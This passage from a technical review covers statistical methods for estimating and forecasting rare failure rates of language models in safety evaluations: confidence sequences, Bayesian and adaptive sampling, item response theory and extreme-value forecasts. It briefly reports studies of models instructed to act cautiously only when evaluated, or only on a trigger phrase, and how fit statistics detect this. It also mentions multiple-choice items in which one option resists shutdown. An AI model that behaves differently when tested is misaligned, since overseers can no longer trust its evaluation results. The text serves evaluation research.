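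With plain sampling and no failures, this method reproduces the rule of three. The largest stake allowed on a rate below $m$ is $\lambda=-1/(1-m)$, which multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-m)$ after every clean run and loses everything at the first failure. After $n$ clean runs the wealth is $(1-m)^{-n}$, which reaches 20 when $m$ is about $3/n$. It is safer to stake half the money this way and keep the other half for cautious bets that survive a failure. The bound after $n$ clean runs is then at most about $3.7/n$, or 7.4 in 100,000 instead of 6 in 100,000 for the constructed grid's budget. This bound is modestly looser, but it allows the results to be checked after every run.

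Steering loosens the upper bound on the failure rate when no run fails. The gambler can't be allowed to lose more than they have, so the largest possible weighted result limits the stakes. If the largest weight is $B$, the all-or-nothing bet gives an upper bound of about $3B/n$ after $n$ runs without a failure. Spreading half of the runs over the whole grid makes the bound twice as large as with plain sampling. Spreading only 5% makes it 20 times as large, or 120 in 100,000. A better betting strategy can't avoid this, because the failures might all be in conditions that receive only the 5% share, and then just 2,500 of the 50,000 runs would provide evidence about them.

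Hsu and Shekhar found the same effect in simulations with 500 questions. With the betting method, a sampling rule designed to make the gambler's wealth grow fastest needed many more queries than uniform sampling, even though it was given the true chance of success on every question. The rule gave some questions a very small chance of being sampled, which forced the stakes down. A second construction, based on likelihood ratios, was less sensitive to small sampling chances, but wrong predictions hurt it more. No rule was best in all five of their realistic settings, and betting with uniform sampling was competitive in each. But the target widths ran from 5 to 15 percentage points, and 5 points is about 450 times the failure rate in the constructed grid.

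### What a Bayesian posterior assumes

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to choosing runs adaptively. It gives each prompt's rate its own Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior. After $r$ positive results in $n$ runs of a prompt, the posterior is Beta($\alpha+r$, $\beta+n-r$). Drawing from these posteriors gives a distribution for any summary of the benchmark, including the average rate, the worst prompt's rate, and the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold.

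The evaluator chooses the next run that looks likely to most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed the threshold. This choice uses either the posterior averages or Thompson sampling, in which the evaluator draws a random rate for each prompt from its posterior and treats the drawn rates as true. Prompts whose rates are still uncertain sometimes get extreme draws, so they keep getting tested.

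Using the posterior averages worked slightly better. It reached the accuracy of an even allocation with 40% fewer runs on questions requiring web search, 47% fewer on household tasks in a simulated environment and 48% fewer on comparisons of two models. It saved no runs when estimating how many of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused almost all of them almost always, so every request needed many runs to confirm that it cleared the threshold, and none was a better choice for the next run than the others. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of runs, but the 95% case is the one most like a rare-failure evaluation.

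A posterior doesn't depend on why the evaluator chose each run, so adaptive choices and early stopping don't invalidate it. But it is only as reliable as the prior and statistical model behind it, and with few runs per condition it depends mostly on the prior. Kher and colleagues repeated the JailbreakBench test with five different priors. After an average of five runs per prompt, the typical error in the estimated count differed between priors by as much as 70 prompts out of 100.

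The problem is extreme on a large grid. In their adaptive experiments, Kher and colleagues use a prior with both parameters equal to 0.5, which averages one half. Suppose an evaluator applied it to the constructed grid, ran 50,000 conditions once each and saw no failures. The posterior average would be 25% for each tested condition and 50% for each of the others. Because the model treats all the conditions as independent, their uncertainties nearly cancel out in the average, and the 95% interval for the grid-average rate would run from about 44.7% to 44.9%, although the true rate is 0.011%. Kher and colleagues designed the method for small benchmarks with many runs of each prompt, but even 50 runs without a failure leave a condition with a posterior average of 1%. To be usable for rare failures, a prior has to be based on how rare failures are in the other conditions.

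Adaptive sampling can also make a wrong statistical model fail faster. In a simulated test with scores from 1 to 5, one model assumed that each item's scores cluster around a single level, but the judge's scores for some items clustered at both ends of the scale. Adaptive sampling concentrated on those items, and the model's 90% intervals contained the true value only 13% to 23% of the time. With a more flexible model, the intervals contained it at least 98% of the time.

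### Finding failures is a different task

Developers who want to fix failures need examples of them, so a sample biased toward failures is useful. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a version of Thompson sampling that multiplies each drawn failure rate by a severity score, such as 5 for an irreversible action or 1 for a simple lookup. They replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o customer-service agent in 70 airline scenarios. With 50 trials, the best version found 86.1% of the weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 24.9% for uniform allocation.

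A much simpler rule, which usually picks the scenario with the highest product of observed failure rate and score, found 82.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from favouring scenarios that matter and have already failed. The best version also used features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, to guess the failure rates of scenarios it had not yet tried. This helped only with budgets of up to 100 trials.

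The published figures imply that about 87% of the steered trials failed, against about 43% under uniform allocation. Treating the 87% as the agent's failure rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of two. The evaluator also can't correct it afterwards in the usual way, because rules of this kind may give a scenario practically no chance of selection. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against the opposite mistake of treating a scenario as safe because the method stopped testing it.

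Failures in this test were common, and there were far more trials than scenarios. On the constructed grid, Thompson sampling without scenario features would accomplish almost nothing. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, each untested condition gets a random draw between 0 and 1, and with about 200,000 untested conditions, the highest draw almost always belongs to one of them. Over the whole budget, the method would return only about once to a condition that had already failed. The rest of the time, it would try new conditions at random, as plain sampling does.

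Steering on a grid this size therefore depends on predicting which conditions can fail among those that have not been run or have not yet failed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measures how well this works on real prompts. After five runs of each prompt, a classifier used wording and meaning to rank the prompts that had not failed by how likely they were to fail. Longer testing then showed which could fail. The top-ranked 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts with hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well as the classifier.

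Running flagged prompts finds up to two and a half times as many failures as running the same number chosen at random, but it makes the estimate of a rate only slightly more precise. If a flagged tenth of the constructed grid held 25.4% of the expected failures, the best split of runs between flagged and unflagged conditions would reduce the relative standard error from 43% to 42%. The predictor in the example at the start of this section was far better, with 83% of the worst conditions in the 1% of the grid it flagged. The maths templates show that failures can be that predictable, at least when one number in the problem triggers most of them.

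## Can item response theory fill in conditions that were never run?

Evaluators can use predictions of which conditions fail to choose what to run, and could also use them in place of results for conditions they never run. The best-known method for this is item response theory (IRT), which educational testers use to compare students who answered different questions. AI researchers use it to compare models on a small part of a benchmark.

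### The two-parameter model

The two-parameter version of IRT gives each AI model one number, its trait $\theta$, and each test item two, a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. In a safety test, the trait is the tendency to respond safely. The probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ is

$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}},$$

and the probability of a failure is $1-P_{mj}$. A model whose trait equals the item's difficulty fails half the time. Discrimination sets how quickly failures become rarer above that point. With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty fails 12% of the time, and a model two units above it fails 1.8% of the time.

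Calibration requires earlier models' results on the same items. A fitting program searches for the traits, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable, usually on a scale where the traits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To test a new model, the evaluator keeps the item parameters fixed, runs the model on some of the items and estimates only its trait. The formula then gives a failure probability for every other item.

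These predictions depend on strong assumptions. A single trait has to explain how the models differ, and responses have to be independent once that trait is known. The failure probability has to follow the logistic curve all the way down to zero. The item parameters also have to be the same for the new model as for the earlier ones.

### Choosing the next item

Fisher information measures how much a response to an item narrows the uncertainty about the trait, on average:

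$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2P_j(1-P_j).$$

An item's information is highest when the item discriminates sharply and the model has an even chance of passing it. For a model with a trait of 1, an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 has an information of 1. An item with the same discrimination but a difficulty of −1, which the model passes 98% of the time, has an information of 0.07, so it takes about 14 such items to learn as much about the model's trait.

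Computerised adaptive testing starts with an estimate of the trait, runs the most informative item for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The estimate's standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the items run. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) stopped testing when this standard error fell below a threshold. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with 5,600 items, their trait estimates after 41 items differed from the full-benchmark estimates by 0.157 on average.

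### Two studies on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked whether a short adaptive test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark did. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random items did.

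| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Spagliardi and colleagues say adaptive testing needs roughly 100 times fewer items than random selection on benchmarks where discrimination varies widely between items. But the reduction is 949-fold on AIR-Bench and only 16-fold on WMDP, where discrimination varies slightly more than on AIR-Bench. On SafetyBench, where discrimination also varies widely, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

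A correct ranking is also weak evidence that the estimated failure rates are accurate, since halving every model's estimated rate would leave the order unchanged. The ranking is least reliable among the safest models. On Anthropic Red Team, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to trait values almost five units apart. A model with a score of 99.9% failed one item in 1,000, so one more failure would double its observed failure rate.

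In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked at scores as well as rankings. They collected one response per item from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. On three of the benchmarks, estimates of the full score from ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

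They also built three fixed tests of 25 items each. On models outside the calibration set, the tests had typical errors of 4 to 7 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare models that fail often, but 4 points is more than 350 times the average rate in the constructed grid.

The assumption of a single trait did not hold. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' benchmark-level traits, while three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. When the researchers averaged OR-Bench-Hard with two refusal benchmarks, the ranking from 25 adaptive items had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised the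 correlation to 0.96.

### Checking whether a model fits the curve

An AI model that fails easy items and passes hard ones doesn't fit the item response curves, even if its overall score looks normal. Person-fit statistics measure this misfit by comparing the probability of the model's responses with the probability expected at its estimated trait level.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested such a statistic on models instructed in a system prompt to act with maximum caution because they were being evaluated. The instruction applied to every item, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It caught only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, because a model that is always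 cautious looks like one that is simply safer. Comparing the trait estimate with an earlier one for the same model caught 84% of these always-cautious runs.

These checks work when many responses change, but they can't detect a rare failure that never appears in the test. The person-fit check used 196 items, and 196 random runs of the constructed grid would contain no failures 98% of the time.

### Filling in prompts

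An evaluator can apply the same idea to different prompts for a single AI model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval, in which each prompt template plays the part of a test-taker. In its basic form, every question has the same discrimination, so the probability of a correct answer depends only on the template's trait minus the question's difficulty. The method runs a small, balanced selection of template–question pairs and estimates template $i$'s accuracy over $J$ questions as

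$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\text{ tested}}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\text{ untested}}\hat P_{ij}\right),$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $\hat P_{ij}$ is the predicted probability of one. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of how performance varied across 100 templates, using only as many runs as two templates would take in full.

PromptEval needs no results from earlier models, which is a large advantage on a big grid. Running 100 earlier models once in each condition of the constructed grid would take 24 million runs. Maia Polo and colleagues also let the traits and difficulties depend on features of the templates and questions, so there are fewer numbers to estimate.

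The basic form has no interactions between factors. Suppose an AI model is tested with five system prompts in five languages. With each prompt, it fails 10% of the time in one language, a different one for each prompt, and never fails in the other four. Even with unlimited data, the fitted item response model would assign a 2% failure rate to all 25 combinations. The average would be right, but the estimated worst-condition rate would be a fifth of the true rate, and the 20 combinations that never fail would look risky.

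### Pooling similar conditions

A hierarchical model assumes that conditions resemble one another without assuming that they are the same. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. A simple version gives each group of results its own log-odds $\eta_j=\ln[p_j/(1-p_j)]$ and assumes that these come from a common bell curve:

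$$\eta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma^2).$$

The centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ are also unknown and have their own priors. Each group's estimate is a compromise between the group's own results and the common centre, and estimates for groups with fewer results move further towards the centre. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It makes estimates more stable when each group has only a few runs, as is common with expensive agent tests.

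In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, each with a 95% credible interval that extended no more than 3 percentage points from the estimate. (A credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior and the statistical model are right.) The overall estimate was halfway between these two rates, although there were five times as many reasoning questions.

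With so much data, pooling hardly changed the estimates for the two domains. It can change the estimate for a lone bad condition enormously. Suppose the other conditions suggest a bell curve centred on log-odds of −9, or about 1 failure in 8,000 runs, with a spread of 1. A condition with a true rate of 1 in 10 then fails twice in 20 runs. If $k$ is the number of failures in $n$ runs, the peak of the posterior for its log-odds satisfies

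$$\eta=\mu+\sigma^2(k-np).$$

The estimated rate is about 0.09%, more than 100 times too low. Each failure can raise the log-odds by at most $\sigma^2$, so with a spread of 1, each failure multiplies the odds by at most 2.7. The estimate is only 4.1% after 10 failures in 100 runs, and 9.2% after 90 in 900.

This much caution would be right if the bell curve were right. A rate of 1 in 10 is almost seven standard deviations above the curve's centre. Under the curve, about one condition in 200 billion would have a rate that high, but in the constructed grid it is one in 1,000. A distribution that made extreme rates more likely would pull the estimate down less. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes agent tasks that models tended to solve either always or never, and a statistical model that allowed extra variation fitted those results better. But the evaluator can only judge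 how likely extreme rates should be from the bad conditions already found.

### Rare rates depend on the tail of the curve

A run in a condition where the model fails 1 time in 10,000 provides about 1/2,500 as much Fisher information as a run in an equally discriminating condition where it fails half the time. Adaptive testing therefore avoids rare-failure conditions and infers their failure rates from results in other conditions.

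In theory, item response theory can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer runs than direct counting. After $n$ runs in a condition where the model fails half the time, the standard error of the trait is $2/(a\sqrt n)$. When failures are rare, the logarithm of the failure rate falls by $a$ for each unit of the trait, so the predicted rate in another condition with the same discrimination has a relative standard error of about $2/\sqrt n$. If the curve is right, 400 runs are therefore enough to estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, while direct counting needs a million runs for the same precision. The reduction depends entirely on the curve being right in a region where the evaluator has made no runs.

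The bell curve provides an alternative with almost the same shape in the middle. If the failure probability is the tail area of a normal distribution instead of a logistic function, the two curves can match to within one percentage point everywhere. Their tails are nevertheless very different:

| Standard deviations above the difficulty | Failure rate, logistic curve | Failure rate, normal curve | Ratio |
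|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.9% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 35 |
| 5 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10 million | 700 |

Tests in the middle of the range can hardly distinguish the logistic curve from the normal one. Four standard deviations from the middle, an evaluator would need about 2,700 runs without a failure to rule out the rate the logistic curve predicts. If the normal curve's rate is right, the evaluator would need about 95,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Those runs test the condition directly, so the evaluator would no longer need the curve for that condition.

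Both curves also fall to zero for a safe enough model, and real failure rates may not. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a four-parameter version with a lower limit $c$ and an upper limit $d$ on the probability of a correct answer:

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

If $d$ is 0.999, even an arbitrarily capable model fails on average once in 1,000 runs. The fitted $d$ was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 items. But with 114 models and one response from each, an item with a $d$ of exactly 0.999 would produce no extra failures 89% of the time, so the data can't distinguish it from an item with a $d$ of 1.

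Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the four-parameter version never fitted their benchmarks well enough to justify its extra parameters. With about 170 models per benchmark, this result is evidence about the middle of the curve and doesn't rule out a small failure rate that persists in the safest models.

### A precise trait is not a precise failure rate

Adaptive tests often report a standard error for the trait. This can be converted into an interval for a failure rate, but the interval reflects only uncertainty in the trait. For example, if a condition has a discrimination of 2 and the new model's trait is 4.6 units above the condition's difficulty, the predicted failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With a standard error of 0.1 for the trait, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 in 10,000.

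That interval treats the item parameters as known. The failure rate is 1 in 1,000 if the discrimination is really 1.5, and 1 in 100,000 if it is 2.5. A 25% error therefore changes the rate tenfold, and errors of that size are realistic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and calibrated each separately. On HarmBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 76%.

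Some methods include uncertainty about the items. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds it to a neural-network version of IRT that previously gave only point estimates. Its predictions on held-out responses were well calibrated only when it treated difficulty as uncertain and discrimination as fixed. That may work well for ordinary benchmark items, but it leaves out uncertainty about discrimination, the parameter that matters most when a model's ability is far from an item's difficulty.

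The predicted probability may also not be a condition rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recorded one response per item at temperature zero. A predicted failure probability of 10% could mean that every model with that trait fails in 10% of its runs, or that 10% of such models fail every time and the others never do. One response per item can't distinguish these cases. A particular deployed model would have a failure rate of 10% in the first case and either 0% or 100% in the second.

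### Failures that no earlier model showed

Items that every calibration model passes don't help distinguish those models, so researchers usually remove them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items with no variation, and Li and colleagues dropped items that models passed more than 95% of the time. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models agreed, many of them from safety tests.

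This is sensible for ranking models, but it removes the conditions where a rare failure would be new information. If 192 models each had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in some condition and were each run once, there would be an 83% chance that all of them passed. The condition would then drop out of the calibration. Keeping it would help little, because with no recorded failures, the estimates of its difficulty and discrimination would come almost entirely from the priors.

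A new model may also fail where the earlier ones were genuinely safe. Its trait can't show this, because the trait only sets the model's position on curves fitted to other models' behaviour. Evidence on how well calibration carries over comes mainly from capability tests. Li and colleagues report that item parameters transferred reasonably well to newer models and to model families they had left out. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), new models on the HELM Lite benchmarks were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever method was used to pick the tests.

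Some results from the new model help predict the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts benchmark scores for each of 27 models using only models released before it. Adding a few of the new model's scores improved the predictions more than adding further earlier models did. But a few runs can correct only the prediction errors they reveal, and they will probably miss a failure that may occur only once in 10,000 runs.

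IRT has no special advantage as a predictor either. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted full benchmark scores with a form of regression that allows for combinations of questions. When they had data from 30 or more earlier models, this regression generally gave smaller errors than the IRT-based methods they compared it with.

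### Correcting the predictions with real runs

The evaluator can avoid relying on any of these assumptions by using the predictions only as a baseline. Let $\hat p_c$ be the predicted failure rate in condition $c$, fixed before the test. The evaluator draws $n$ conditions at random from a grid of $N$ equally weighted ones, runs each and computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\hat p_c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\hat p_{c_i}).$$

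Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. It is Wu and colleagues' estimate without the steering, so it is also unbiased even if the predictions are worthless.

Prediction-powered inference applies the same principle more widely by combining many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to rank models from many comparisons judged by a language model and a much smaller number judged by people.

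Wu and colleagues tested their steered version on benchmark accuracy, using about 2,200 older models for calibration and 2,200 newer ones for testing. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, and coverage did not decline for more recent models. The predictions may have become less accurate for newer models, but that would only have widened the intervals. Hsu and Shekhar use the same kind of predictions in their confidence sequences.

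As with the steered version, the gain is small when failures are rare. With random draws, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\operatorname{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]+\operatorname{Var}(p_c-\hat p_c)\Big).$$

Predictions can reduce only the second term, which is just 9% of the total in the constructed grid when no predictions are used. If the predictor assigned a rate of 1 in 10 to 240 harmless conditions and missed the harmful ones, the variance would be 9% higher than with no predictions.

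Predictions could reduce the variance more if failures were deterministic. If 26 conditions always failed and the rest never did, all the variance would come from differences between conditions, and perfect predictions would remove it. But a predictor calibrated on models that never failed in those 26 conditions would give them the same low rate as their neighbours, so subtracting its predictions would remove almost none of the variance.

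The usual interval also remains unreliable. Suppose the predictor gives every condition in the constructed grid a rate of 5 in 100,000, and the evaluator makes 5,000 random runs. There is a 58% chance that none of them fails. The correction then cancels the prediction exactly, so the estimate and its standard error are both zero, as they would be without a predictor. The rule of three, which doesn't use the predictions, gives an upper limit of 60 in 100,000.

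## Can failure rates be forecast beyond the range that was tested?

A test of 50,000 runs will almost certainly miss a kind of request that comes up once in ten million, but a popular service may receive several such requests a day. Real runs can correct a prediction only for conditions like those in the sample. To estimate anything rarer, the evaluator has to find a pattern in the test results and assume that it continues outside the tested range.

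### Why the largest of many values is predictable

Suppose an evaluator measures a model's failure rate on each of 1,000 random queries, and the model will later receive 100,000 more from the same source. The query with the highest failure rate is equally likely to be any of the 101,000, so it has a 99% chance of being one of the new ones. This holds however the rates are distributed, but it doesn't show how much higher that query's rate will be than the highest rate measured.

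Extreme value theory tries to answer this from the shape of the distribution's upper tail. Give each query a score that rises with its failure rate, and let $S(x)$ be the share of queries that score above $x$. The highest score among $n$ independent queries is at most $x$ with probability

$$\bigl(1-S(x)\bigr)^n\approx e^{-nS(x)}.$$

For large $n$, only the tail of the distribution affects the result. If the tail falls off exponentially, so that $S(x)=e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, the probability becomes

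$$\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu-\beta\ln n)/\beta}\right).$$

This is a Gumbel distribution. The number of queries appears only in the term $\beta\ln n$, so multiplying the number of queries by ten raises the typical highest score by $2.3\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem covers other tails as well. If the distribution of the highest of $n$ values, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as $n$ grows, that shape is one of three. The Gumbel shape arises from exponential and normal tails, the Fréchet shape from heavier tails such as the Pareto, and the Weibull shape from many distributions with an upper limit. The theorem does not determine which shape applies to a given model or how many queries it takes to get close to that shape. It also requires the queries to be independent draws from one distribution.

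### A forecast from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this theory to forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They start from each query's elicitation probability $p$, which is the condition rate for that query, and convert it into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1.

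Next they rank the scores. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for a query about as rare as 1 in 1,000, the second highest for 1 in 500, and so on. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm of this rarity is a straight line in the score, $\ln S=a\psi+b$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The forecast for the score that one query in $n$ exceeds is

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},$$

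which they convert back to a probability with $p=e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The table shows an invented example, in which the line passes through two observed points.

| How rare the query is | Failure rate | $-\ln p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |
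| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds. The evaluator never saw a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 but forecasts that, among a million queries, one will fail 6.5% of the time.

The same line also gives the share of queries whose failure rate exceeds a threshold. Together with the measured rates, the line gives the chance that the model fails at least once if it answers each of $n$ queries once.

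### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. Measuring millions of failure rates by repeated sampling would have taken too many runs, so they mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets.

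Another experiment used about 100,000 system prompts written for ordinary uses such as sales or medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown.

The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

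| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest rate, misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The log-normal model does worse because its fit depends mainly on ordinary queries and because a bell curve's tail falls faster than an exponential one. It underestimated the highest rate for a harmful sentence 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

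An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method doesn't provide an interval that an evaluator could use to identify those forecasts, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

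A smaller test, closer to a real safety evaluation, sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 queries per setting and checked for the keyword anywhere in the answer. Forecasts of the highest rate were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest rate in the test would not rise. When the highest rate was below 50% in the test but above it later, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. These failures were common enough to measure with a few hundred runs per query.

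That would not be true in the constructed grid. If the evaluator ran 1,000 conditions 50 times each, only one or two of them would typically show any failure, and fitting the line requires ten. Even exact rates wouldn't be enough. A typical sample of 1,000 conditions contains one that fails 1 time in 10 and nine that fail 1 time in 1,000. A line fitted to those ten points forecasts a worst-condition rate of 94% for the whole grid, but the true rate is 10%. The tail of this grid isn't exponential, because no condition has a failure rate above 1 in 10.

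### A rarer kind of query breaks the line

In the invented example above, suppose that one query in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no query with the phrase, in which case the fitted line is unchanged. The forecast for the worst of a million queries is still a failure rate of about 6.5%, but about ten of the million will contain the phrase and fail 50% of the time. The evaluator would need about 300,000 test queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the phrase.

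A good fit to the top ten scores doesn't rule out a rarer kind of query with higher scores, because all ten may come from the more common kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the assumption that the test includes the kinds of query with the highest scores from the assumption that the tail stays straight. They point out that no forecast based on common inputs can work when the model's behaviour on those inputs indicates little about its behaviour on rare ones.

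They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest failure rates for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. The second set was only about eight times as large as the first, a much smaller increase than Jones and colleagues attempted.

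Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model so that a line fitted to the test set predicts the highest scores in the deployment set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. The forecast could still be wrong if deployment includes a kind of input that was also absent from the training data.

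### Rewordings on both sides of the split

Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates to predict the worst failure rate among unseen queries. They took the 7,725 rewordings described earlier (25 for each of 309 queries) and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. If $G(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a failure rate of at most $\tau$, they estimate the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ as

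$$1-G(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions closely matched the deployment set at several thresholds. This shows that the importance sampling estimates are consistent enough to describe a population of queries. The estimates measure the probability of any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence. Forecasting is much easier in this test than it would be for new queries, because rewordings of the same query appear in both the evaluation and deployment sets. With 25 rewordings per query, there is only about a 4% chance that at least one of the 309 queries has no rewording in the evaluation set. A harder test would put all the rewordings of a query in the same set.

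The method also doesn't extrapolate. Angell and colleagues use the observed distribution without fitting a tail, and the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. $G(\tau)$ is 1 above the highest rate in the evaluation set, so the method predicts no chance of a higher rate, however many queries there are. The rule of three gives a more cautious answer. If none of about 2,320 independent evaluation queries exceeds a threshold, up to 0.13% of the population still could, or about seven of the next 5,400 queries. This limit assumes that later queries come from the same population, which the evaluator can't check before they arrive.

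### Following a trend from a less safe model

An evaluator can also extrapolate from one model to another. Reichherzer and colleagues did this using the slope of the failure rate at a single setting. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Pernice and Aranguri instead measured the rate at several settings and fitted a line through the results.

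They use Qwen 3 4B and an altered version with its internal "refusal direction" removed, so that it answers harmful requests much more often. For each token, they mix the logits of the two models:

$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{altered}}.$$

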